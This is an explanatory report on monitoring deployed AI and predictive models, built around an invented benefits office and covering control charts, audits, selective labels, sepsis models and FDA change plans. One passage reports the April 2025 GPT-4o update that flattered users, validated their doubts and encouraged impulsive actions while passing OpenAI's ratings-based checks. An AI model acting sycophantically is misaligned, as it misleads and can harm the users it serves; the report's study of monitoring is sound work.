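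The alterations were artificial, and both classifiers fell short of the quality the researchers had required in advance. Two better classifiers showed the same gap between alarms and harm. The exact figures do not apply to the invented office, because none of these experiments involved a language model, whose inputs and errors are very different. The office still needs to test a signal before relying on it. Its experts already check a random sample each week. After a few months, the office can compare their results with the input changes, confidence marks and disagreements, and keep only the signals that moved with the error rate.

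Until then, a drift alarm is a good reason for experts to read more cases, especially of the kind that has changed, but a week without alarms doesn't justify reading fewer. The office can also use an automated grader to score more outputs than experts could read, if it keeps correcting the grader's results against new expert scores.

### How often to monitor each class

NIST does not specify how often to monitor. Workshop participants asked whether monitoring should happen at fixed intervals or after events such as a model update, and one asked whether "continuous" monitoring really has to be continuous.

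*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sorts each way a system could cause harm into one of four tiers. The tier depends on how bad the consequence would be, how many cases are exposed, whether anyone has shown that the safeguards work, whether the evidence is current, and whether people would detect a failure before it does harm. Harms with serious consequences and unproven safeguards belong in Tier 1. Those with severe or irreversible consequences stay in Tier 1 or 2, however good the safeguards are.

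| Tier | Automated check of signals | Human review | Retest of safeguards | Longest approval before renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| 2 | Daily | Monthly | Every quarter | 180 days |
| 3 | Weekly | Every quarter | Twice a year | 365 days |
| 4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

Srivastava calls these frequencies illustrative defaults and says that nobody has tested whether the tiers prevent more harm than other ways of dividing the same effort. He is an independent researcher, and his paper's only worked example is an invented customer-service agent. Still, the rules give some sensible results for the benefits office. Refusals belong in Tier 1 because reviewers miss many errors and a claimant can fall behind on rent before anyone notices. Payment corrections go in Tier 2 because there are so many of them and a caseworker has only a minute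 for each. Letters go in Tier 3 as long as nobody has measured how well caseworkers edit them. If a test showed that the editing works, the letters could move to Tier 4.

Under the framework, an office that cannot afford all the monitoring its tiers require should fund the highest tiers first, reserve some capacity for random audits, and give the responsible managers a list of whatever remains unmonitored. The framework does not allow moving a decision to a lower tier to save money. This rule is useful even for an office that ignores the rest of the framework, because it prevents the office from calling a decision low-risk just because it lacks reviewers.

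An office can assess any proposed frequency of checks by estimating how much harm a delay in detecting errors would do. If the error rate for corrections rises from 2% to 5%, the assistant makes 45 more mistakes a week, which cost claimants £120 each, or £5,400 in total. The alarm takes 2.3 weeks longer with 50 weekly checks than with 200, so the smaller sample costs claimants about £12,600 more each time. The extra 150 checks cost £750 a week but also find three ordinary mistakes worth £360, so the net cost is £390 a week, or about £20,000 a year. On these figures, the larger sample pays for itself if the error rate jumps like this about three times every two years, which might well happen if the supplier updates the assistant often.

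The timing of the checks matters as well as their number. Reading 200 corrections once a month takes about as much work as reading 50 a week. But if the error rate jumps to 5% just after a monthly sample, the average wait for an alarm is nearly eight weeks, compared with about four for weekly samples. However, weekly sampling also produces more false alarms.

For refusals, the office doesn't need a sample, because experts read all 200 files each week before any claimant loses money. Suppose they normally find errors in 0.5% of the recommendations. With a limit of three standard deviations, four errors in a week trigger an alarm. This gives roughly one false alarm a year while the rate stays at 0.5%. If the rate rises to 2%, the alarm comes after about 1.8 weeks on average. The experts have already stopped the errors they found, so the office uses the chart here to detect whether the assistant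 has become worse.

Letters need much less checking. If caseworkers normally find faults in 5% of letters, the office could check 100 a month and raise an alert if twelve or more are faulty. A jump to 15% would usually trigger the alert in the first sample, which would take about three hours and twenty minutes to read.

Regular checks are not enough when something important changes between them. R-BED therefore requires a reassessment after such changes, as does the office's protocol for refusals, but the size of the reassessment depends on which evidence the change affects. The office would have to test refusals again after adopting a new model, but not necessarily after adopting a new letter template.

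### How many organisations monitor

Some of the best figures come from a national survey of hospitals in the United States. According to the US health department's technology office, ASTP (2025), 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 79% of these hospitals monitored the AI after introducing it and 82% evaluated its accuracy.

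These figures include hospitals that check only a few of their models. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analysed the 2024 survey and found that 53% of hospitals using predictive models monitored most or all of them after deployment, 66% evaluated most or all for accuracy, and 53% did so for bias. About a third did none of the three for most of their models.

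Even 53% may overstate how much useful monitoring takes place, because hospitals reported on themselves, about half of those surveyed responded, and "monitoring" could mean anything from a weekly chart to an annual meeting. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 US hospitals in which well-funded health systems evaluated their models more often than rural hospitals and those serving the poorest areas. Manufacturers seem to do no better, since Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

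The survey asked about checks on predictive models, not language models, for which right answers are often harder to define. In 2024, nearly a third of hospitals used a language model within their patient records. Among hospitals that did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models, 28% did.

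## What feedback detects and what it misses

The hypothetical benefits office draws its own samples for its control charts. It also learns about errors it wasn't looking for when caseworkers reject recommendations, claimants complain or appeal, or mistakes come to light months later. This feedback takes little work to collect and sometimes arrives before the charts show a problem. But the office hears only about errors that somebody notices and acts on, so they are rarely typical of the errors it makes.

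| Source | Errors it can reveal | Likely delay in the invented office | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overrides | Wrong recommendations that a caseworker recognises | Hours | Those she accepts, and cases where the assistant should have recommended something |
| Ratings and complaints | Broken, slow or unpleasant outputs | Days to weeks | Wrong answers that people like, and errors affecting people who don't complain |
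| Appeals | Wrong refusals, including some that look right on file | Months | Errors affecting people who do not or cannot appeal |
| Later outcomes | Wrong predictions | Days to years | Errors in cases where the decision changed or hid the outcome |
| Incident reports | Severe or unusual failures | Days to months | Harm that nobody connects with the assistant |

### Staff overrides

An override occurs when a caseworker rejects the assistant's recommendation. Overrides are the fastest kind of feedback, and each comes with a file and usually a reason. But the override rate is a poor estimate of the error rate, because it depends on the caseworkers as much as on the assistant.

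Suppose an assistant recommends refusing a benefit 200 times in a week, 10 of those recommendations are wrong, and caseworkers recognise and override six of the 10. If caseworkers later have less time and recognise only three, the override rate falls from 3% to 1.5%, and a manager could easily conclude that the assistant has improved.

Some overrides are mistakes. In the dermatology experiment, the AI was often right when a person disagreed with it. An expert should therefore read a random sample of rejected recommendations and another of accepted ones.

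### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

Before launching the update, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing the models on ratings, preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the update.

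The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. Some testers had noticed a sign of the problem before the public did.

User ratings may have helped cause the fault as well as failing to reveal it. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, it said it believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings encourages it, and testing with their ratings makes the result look like an improvement. In its first statement,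 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The invented office would have the same problem if it asked claimants to rate their letters. A letter that wrongly promises a back payment will probably get a better rating than a correct letter that explains why there is none. The claimant discovers the error weeks later, when the money does not arrive, and nobody asks her to rate the letter again.

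One correct warning doesn't establish that testers' doubts are reliable, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. But following up on a doubt takes little work. If OpenAI had asked the testers what felt wrong and written a few dozen prompts to test for it, it might have measured the problem before launch.

### Complaints and six faults at Anthropic

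Anthropic has published two accounts of faults that made its Claude models worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the servers that run the models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to the programming tool Claude Code and two related products.

| Fault | Time until the fix or reversal | What revealed it | What missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
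| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 (30 days) | User reports led to an investigation | Routine evaluations |
| Stray characters and code errors appeared in answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 (8 days) | The same investigation | Routine evaluations |
| A compiler fault sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Late August to 12 September 2025 (over two weeks) | The same investigation, then more user reports | Routine evaluations |
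| Claude Code did less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 (34 days) | User complaints | Internal tests, which found only a slight loss |
| Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 (15 days) | User complaints | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use |
| An instruction to keep answers short made the code worse | 16 to 20 April 2026 (4 days) | A broader set of evaluations | Weeks of internal testing |

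In both years, Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. A calculation with invented complaint rates helps to explain why. The server fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 5% of faulty ones. If every affected answer was faulty, the overall complaint rate would rise from 1% to 1.03%, which no one would notice. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributes requests made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. Under the same assumptions, the complaint rate in that hour would be 1.64%.

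The fault also affected some users much more than others, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. Some people got a string of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. The three faults of 2026 had a similar effect because each reached different users at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied with when people used the tool and which features they relied on.

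The evaluations missed the faults for several reasons. In 2025, Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so its test scores hardly moved. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. In 2026, staff often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated change to the display hid the lost reasoning in most of their sessions. After Anthropic started looking for causes, a broader set of evaluations showed that the instruction about short answers had caused a 3% drop. Complaints can therefore prompt a search even when they are too muddled to identify the fault.

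Even so, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that people are satisfied. After Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, it added notices and a selector so users could easily raise it. Most kept the lower setting, but complaints continued until Anthropic reversed the change. People often leave a default alone whether or not it suits them, and caseworkers who rarely override an assistant may be doing the same.

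Slow investigations also damage trust. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints, and that some had cancelled their subscriptions. People who expect a company to dismiss their complaints may stop reporting errors, which would make the next fault harder to find.

All of these users could see their answers and judge at least some of them. A programmer notices when code doesn't run, but a claimant who receives a letter that confidently misstates a rule she has never read may see no reason to complain. Both companies chose which failures to describe and supplied all the figures, so we can't tell from these cases how often user reports are the first sign of a failure.

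### Appeals

Suppose the invented office had sent out 1,000 refusals without expert review, and 50 were wrong. If only five of the 50 people affected appealed, and all five won, the error rate estimated from successful appeals would be 0.5%, when the true rate is 5%.

Appeals can also suggest an error rate that is far too high. If 15 people who were correctly refused also appeal and lose, five of the 20 appeals succeed. A critic can say that a quarter of contested refusals are wrong, and the manager can reply that only 0.5% of all refusals were overturned. Both figures are accurate, but neither is close to the actual error rate of 5%.

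Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. Say half of the 1,000 people get help from an advice centre. The office wrongly refuses 15 of them, and three appeal successfully. It wrongly refuses 35 of the people without help, and two appeal successfully. Measured by successful appeals, the error rate is 0.6% for people with help and 0.4% for people without it. The true rates are 3% and 7%, so an office that used appeals to decide where to add checks would choose the wrong group.

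The results also come late. If a claimant has a month to appeal and a hearing takes another three, a fault that starts in January appears in the appeal figures in May, after the assistant has made about 3,400 more recommendations.

Appeals can reveal errors that even an expert would miss. If a hospital letter never reached a claimant's file, the refusal looks right to anyone who reads only the file, but she can bring the letter to her hearing. The office should therefore read every successful appeal to learn what caused the error, even though the number of appeals is a poor measure of accuracy.

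### Selective labels

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem called selective labels. Labels are recorded reference answers, and they are selective when earlier decisions determine which cases get one. The term is usually credited to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) quotes that paper's description of outcomes as "a consequence of the existing choices of the human decision-makers" and explains its main example, bail. A court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him, so testing a model on released defendants gives little evidence about the people judges tend to detain.

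The invented office has a similar gap in its feedback. A yearly review of paid claims may reveal that a person was not entitled to the money, but refused claims get no yearly review. After a few years, the office's records will contain many wrong payments and few wrong refusals, even if the two are equally common. If the office then adjusted the assistant to avoid the recorded mistakes, the assistant would become stricter and the records would look better. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls using data only from accepted cases a naive solution.

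A common correction gives extra weight to the known cases that most resemble the unknown ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions under which researchers can estimate a single figure. The recorded facts must account for why only some cases have known outcomes, and every kind of case must have some chance of a known outcome. Both assumptions could fail in the invented office. People who appeal may have stronger cases in ways the file does not record, and people who don't speak the language may never appeal.

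Without such assumptions, the data may support only a range. The office knows that five of its 1,000 refusals were wrong and 15 were right. If it assumes nothing about the other 980, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 98.5%. If it assumes that people who appealed are typical, the estimate is 25%.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard corrections often fail even when no relevant fact is missing from the records. It proposes adding data based on decisions that experts make consistently, which can reduce the gap or help to show whether a model trained on such data is unreliable. However, experts can also be consistently wrong. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) praises a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who demonstrated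 it in a criminal justice setting. An office that can look up the right answer in its own files can instead audit a random sample of them, which is easier.

### Outcomes that the prediction changes

Suppose a hospital's model flags 60 of 100 coming emergencies, and staff prevent 40 of those 60 by treating the patients in time. The hospital's records then contain 60 emergencies, of which the model flagged 20. Its sensitivity, the share of emergencies it flags, appears to be 33% when it is really 60%. The apparent sensitivity falls as staff prevent more of the flagged emergencies, and would be 20% if they had prevented 50.

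The alerts also look less accurate than they were. If the model flagged 240 patients in all, a quarter of its alerts were correct, but only 20 of the 240 patients (8%) had a recorded emergency afterward.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) gave this problem its name. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the predicted outcome. The change can also make a prediction come true, as in the earlier example of patients who die because doctors withhold treatment. A hospital that judges a model only by its records could therefore abandon a good model or keep a harmful one.

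Retraining on the new records can make matters worse. The 40 patients whom staff saved are recorded as having had no emergency, so a retrained model may classify similar patients as safe. It then stops flagging them, staff stop treating them early, and the emergencies return. The next round of training corrects this, and the cycle can start again. *Performative Prediction* gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model.

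The preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulates how large the distortion can be. The simulation kept a model's true accuracy constant and increased the number of patients who received a preventive treatment because of the model. When the treated share rose by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the recorded share of correct alerts by about 65%. A hospital would probably have started looking for a fault in the model, even though its accuracy had not changed.

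Outcomes may also arrive too late to be useful. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This shortens the wait, but a model could get worse at predicting later deaths while remaining good at predicting early ones.

### The sepsis models

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that warns hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

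The best-known independent test came three years later, when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital. According to NHLBI, a US government research institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short* reports that only 12% of alerts were correct. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in the vendor's own figures. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

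Staff overrides could have shown that most alerts were false, but not which 1,709 cases were missed, since those cases produced no alert to override. The researchers found them by checking every hospitalization against a separate definition of sepsis.

The vendor had based its own definition on treatment and care, as NHLBI explains, and the model used antibiotics as an input. Such a model can score well by recognising patients doctors are already treating. Results also varied widely between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

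Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. It did better than the first version in all four. However, at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

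This study took place after the new model had gone into use, so its alerts could have affected the results. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics and the patient showed signs of organ trouble. An alert might prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which would give the patient the label the model had predicted. Someone with sepsis whom nobody treated would never get the label. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy by prompting these orders. They also point out that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model. That makes a large new distortion less likely. But the historical rates also come from hospitals with alerts, so the comparison can't show how alerts themselves affect the labels.

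Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by testing the second version silently. For almost six months in 2024, the model scored patients at nine hospitals every 15 minutes, but clinicians never saw the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 under three standard definitions, and the model's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

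The model could not influence doctors during the silent test, but its predictions could still reflect what doctors already suspected. Under one definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Counting only predictions made before cultures or antibiotics did not produce a similar drop. Part of the model's apparent skill may therefore come from patients whom doctors were already worried about, for whom a warning is less useful.

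These improvements do not reach every hospital. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues.

### Incident reports

An incident report describes one failure in detail, including what the system produced, what people did about it and what harm followed. It is the best way to learn about an error so rare that samples will probably miss it. If one letter in 50,000 gave a claimant another person's address, the invented office could check 100 letters a month for decades without finding the error.

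An error rate can't be calculated from reports, because nobody knows how many similar failures went unreported. A rise from three reports a month to six may mean the assistant has become worse, or the office has just trained its staff to report. The people best placed to report a bad refusal are often those who approved it, so the office will receive more reports if reporting an error does not count against them.

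A single office also sees few serious failures, so reports from elsewhere are valuable. But NIST lists a lack of shared information about incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring, and says practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring them. Suppliers' accounts can be very useful when they exist. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem gives the dates of each fault and the platforms it affected, so a customer could work out which outputs to recheck. But it appeared 43 days after the first fault began, and the 2026 account about 50 days after the first change.

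### Random audits

Appeals give the invented office a misleading picture, which it can correct by having experts review a random sample of 200 of its 1,000 refusals. The experts should find that about ten of the 200, or 5%, were wrong. The sample includes people who would never have appealed, in proportion to their numbers.

The audit takes 100 hours of expert time and costs £3,000, but its result is still rough. Ten errors in 200 give a 95% interval for the error rate of about 2.4% to 9%. If the audit included 100 people with advisers and 100 without, it would rank the two groups correctly about 88% of the time, but it would be too small to measure the gap between them precisely. If the experts recognise only 60% of errors, they will find six instead of ten and will need to adjust the estimate for those they missed.

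An audit can also help the office interpret the number of successful appeals. If the audit suggests that about 50 refusals were wrong, and five people appealed successfully, then about one in ten wrongly refused people wins an appeal. Given the audit's margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from one in five to one in 18. The office can then track successful appeals between audits. If they double, either errors have doubled or more of the wrongly refused people are appealing, perhaps because a new advice centre has opened. Another audit can show which.

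Random audits miss errors that don't show in the file. If ten of the 50 wrong refusals look right on file because a document never arrived, the audit will find about eight errors instead of ten. The office could phone the claimants in a small part of the sample to ask what is missing. The audit also leaves about 40 of the wrong refusals unidentified, so it doesn't help most of the people affected. People who never applied because the assistant's letters put them off are not in the sample.

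An audit also needs a right answer that an expert can establish. An expert can usually tell from the evidence and the rules whether a claimant was entitled to a benefit. But an expert who reads a detained defendant's file can only guess whether he would have returned for trial. It is equally hard to know whether a treated patient who stayed well would have done so without the treatment.

### Withholding recommendations

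For such predictions, the most direct remedy is to hide the model's output for some randomly chosen cases and record the outcomes. In the hospital example, suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients would have an emergency without intervention. The hospital lets the model score all 1,000 but hides its alerts for 100 patients chosen at random. About ten of those 100 will have an emergency, and the model will have flagged about six of the ten. That gives the right sensitivity, 60%, because no alert changed the outcome.

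Ten emergencies are too few for a precise estimate, so the 95% interval runs from 26% to 88%. To narrow it to between 50% and 70%, the hospital would have to hide the alerts for about 1,000 patients, and 40 of them would have emergencies that staff would have prevented had they seen the alerts. Ansari and colleagues describe this approach as a perpetual or recurring randomized trial and warn that it becomes harder to justify once a model is part of standard care.

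A silent test before launch, like the one by Dutta and colleagues, is easier to defend because patients lose nothing they already had, but it measures accuracy only for the test period. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both sepsis models silently at the same time, but the hospitals already depended on them for patient care.

Whether it is ethical to hide a recommendation depends on how the recommendation affects the person. Hiding a warning that leads to treatment can hurt a patient. In the invented office, hiding a recommendation to refuse a benefit leaves the caseworker to decide alone, as she did before the office had an assistant. If caseworkers are at least as accurate on their own, the claimant loses nothing. The office could therefore hide a random 5% of refusal recommendations and compare the decisions in those cases with those in the other 95%. This would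 show whether the recommendations lead caseworkers to refuse more people, although at ten cases a week it would take months to get a useful answer.

### Causal adjustment

When withholding alerts would be wrong, an organisation can try to calculate what would have happened without them. Ansari and colleagues propose a method for this. In terms of the hospital example, their correction is

true sensitivity = 1 − missed emergencies / (recorded emergencies + prevented emergencies)

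The hospital recorded 60 emergencies, of which the model missed 40. If it prevented another 40, the result is 1 − 40/100, or 60%.

Prevented emergencies are hard to estimate because they are not in the records. The method compares how many emergencies early treatment prevented before and after the hospital started using the model. Suppose the hospital used to treat 100 of every 1,000 patients early and now treats 300, and early treatment lowers a patient's risk of an emergency by an average of 20 percentage points. Treatment used to prevent 20 emergencies and now prevents 60, so the model accounts for 40. If the true reduction is only 15 points, the model prevented 30 and its sensitivity is 56%. At 25 points, the figures are 50 and 64%.

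Estimating the effect of a treatment from ordinary records is difficult because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients. A simple comparison of treated and untreated patients could make a good treatment look useless or harmful. The hospital has to adjust for everything that affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's risk, and no test can prove that it has included everything. Randomized trials give better evidence where they exist.

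The corrected figures closely matched the true ones in simulations by Ansari and colleagues, but simulations cannot show how well a real hospital would estimate the effect of its treatments. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient or hospital stay, and it assumes the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

Under that last assumption, the outcomes of patients without an alert need no correction. In the example, 40 of the 760 unflagged patients (5.3%) had an emergency, and this rate does not depend on how many flagged patients the staff saved. A hospital can track it with an ordinary control chart. A rise could mean that the model has started to miss more people or that the patients have become sicker. It could also mean that doctors have begun to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, which would break the assumption.

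Some simpler adjustments can mislead. Ansari and colleagues warn that adding the doctor's treatment as a model input may widen the gap between predictions and records, because a model trained on data in which sick patients receive treatment may associate treatment with higher risk. Tracking patients' overall outcomes is worth doing, but it doesn't measure the model's accuracy. Outcomes could fail to improve because doctors ignore good alerts or have no effective treatment to offer.

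Developers can also build a model that accounts for treatment from the start. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes "prediction under intervention", in which the model estimates a patient's outcome under a particular treatment. A doctor can then compare the expected results of treating and not treating. Ideally, developers train these models on data from randomized trials. If they use ordinary records, they need to make the same difficult adjustments.

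The invented office needs none of this for its refusals, because its experts can look up who was entitled to a benefit. The office would need it if it bought a model to predict which tenants will fall behind on their rent. If it offered those tenants help and the help worked, most of them would keep up their payments, and the model would appear to have been wrong about them.

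## Acting on what the checks find

One week, experts at the hypothetical benefits office find eleven errors in their sample of 200 payment corrections. Ten errors are enough to trigger the control chart's alarm, so the office has to decide what to do about that week's other 1,300 corrections and whether to keep using the assistant.

### From the alarm to the restart

The office first confirms that the problem is real. A second expert rereads the eleven corrections, and the quality manager checks that the sample was random and that nobody has changed the scoring guide. The experts then read another 200 corrections from the same week. If they find five or fewer errors, the office closes the alarm. An assistant with the usual 2% error rate would get this result 79% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate only 6% of the time. The office has to choose the limit of five in advance, for the same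 reason it sets its pass mark before a test.

If the experts find nine errors in the second sample, the best estimate of the error rate is 4.5%, from that sample alone. Pooling the samples would give 5%, but the office drew the second only because the first looked bad, so the pooled figure will tend to be too high.

Four experts need about a day to read 200 corrections, and the office can accept that delay. For refusals, it should stop the assistant first and confirm the problem afterwards, because a claimant could lose her home during a delay, while an unnecessary stop takes up some of the caseworkers' time.

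At a 5% error rate, returning to full review costs more than it saves and still lets many errors through. Of the week's 1,500 corrections, 75 are wrong. If experts read all 1,500 and catch 60% of the errors, 30 wrong corrections still go out, as many as the assistant makes in a normal week. The reading takes 250 hours and costs £7,500, and it prevents £5,400 in losses. If most of the errors concern one kind of claim, the office would do better to have caseworkers handle those claims without the assistant.

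Restoring an earlier version is often the quickest fix when the trouble began with an update, as with GPT-4o. This only works if the office has kept the old prompt and documents and the supplier still offers the old model. Restoring an earlier version also brings back any faults that the update fixed. It doesn't help when the rules have changed. If the government has lowered the savings limit, for example, the earlier version will be wrong too.

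To find the cause, the office replays the wrong cases and changes one part of the system at a time. Suppose 13 of the 20 errors concern people paid every two weeks. The assistant treated their wages as weekly, which doubled their calculated income and reduced their benefit. It gets 12 of the 13 cases right with the supplier's previous model and the current prompt, but only one with the current model and the previous prompt, so the new model is the likely cause. The office should replay each case several times because the outputs vary between runs.

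Next, the office fixes past decisions. If the supplier changed the model three weeks earlier, roughly 150 of the 4,500 corrections since then contain the same error, and the weekly samples have found only a few of them. The office can search its records for people with fortnightly wages. If the search produces 400 corrections, experts need 67 hours to read them. They should also read a random sample of the other 4,100, as in an elusion test, in case the search missed some errors. The office then repays the claimants and tells them what happened, since most would never have known to complain.

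Before resuming use, the office tests the repaired assistant on new cases against the pass mark in its protocol, but sometimes it can't wait for the full result. When a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve suggests in its April guidance explaining the model's limitations to the people concerned and either restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The same precautions would suit an emergency repair to how the assistant handles payment corrections, but not refusals, because caseworkers can decide refusals without it.

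### Who responds to each alarm

Each response to a finding needs an owner who can stop the assistant without asking permission. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get changes made. A junior analyst who has to persuade the project's director to act may have the expertise and independence but lacks the standing.

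The invented office could use this table, with a person's name and a deputy's next to each job title.

| | Draft letters | Payment corrections | Refusals and stopped benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 12 faulty letters in the monthly sample of 100, or one wrong appeal deadline | 10 errors in the weekly sample of 200, or a CUSUM total of 8 | 4 errors in a week's 200 files, or two successful appeals with the same cause |
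| First response | A second reader checks the faulty letters within a week | Experts read 200 more corrections within two days | The assistant stops recommending refusals that day, and experts then confirm the errors |
| Limiting the harm | Staff use the old template for the affected kind of letter | Caseworkers take over the affected claims, or the office restores the earlier version | Caseworkers decide without the assistant |
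| Past decisions | Send new letters to people who received a wrong date or amount | Search for similar cases since the fault began, and repay | Reread every refusal since the fault began, or since the last test if nobody knows the date |
| Test before resuming | 103 letters, at most 5 errors | 311 corrections, at most 9 errors for conditional use | The full protocol, with 1,050 cases and at most 2 errors |
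| Owner | Head of correspondence | Head of payments | Head of appeals |

During the retest for refusals, the assistant makes recommendations that caseworkers never see. The head of appeals is responsible for that class of decisions because she deals with the consequences of wrong refusals and gains nothing from restarting the assistant early.

### Changes that call for a new test

The office can prevent some alarms by testing changes before they reach claimants. It should fully test a new model version in every class that uses it, since any kind of output may have changed. It should be nearly as cautious with a new prompt. Anthropic's harmful instruction to keep answers short had passed weeks of internal testing.

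When the office adds new source documents, it needs to test the assistant on the cases they concern and on a smaller sample of other cases. If it adds a long guide to housing costs, for example, the assistant's document search may return that guide instead of the page on savings and cause errors in claims that have nothing to do with housing.

A new group of users can raise the error rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of corrections wrong for employees and 6% for self-employed people. If 10% of claimants are self-employed, the overall rate is 1.5%. If the office takes over a district where 40% are self-employed, the rate there will be 3%.

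A higher-stakes use needs a new test too. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, the Federal Reserve recommends considering further analysis of the new use and its limitations, and reviewing whether existing controls are adequate. The invented office would move the use to a higher class and test it against that class's pass mark. Evidence also goes out of date when nothing has visibly changed, so R-BED gives every approval an expiry date.

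### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices have a stronger reason to sort changes by the testing they need, because a significant change normally requires a new application to the FDA. A 2022 law allows the agency to authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new application, according to a law firm's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

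The December 2024 edition of the guidance explains the three parts in detail. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own test and acceptance criteria. One hypothetical example is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan requires the false-alarm rate to fall significantly and sensitivity to stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the retrained model meets both conditions, the maker can release it without a new application.

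In a variation on the example, the maker notices that the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. The maker would need a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The change is no longer authorised and needs a new application, because the FDA agreed to the method as well as the change.

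When a change fails its test, the maker has to record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may test again if it finds the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable for a problem like a corrupted file, but a company in a hurry has an incentive to find such a cause.

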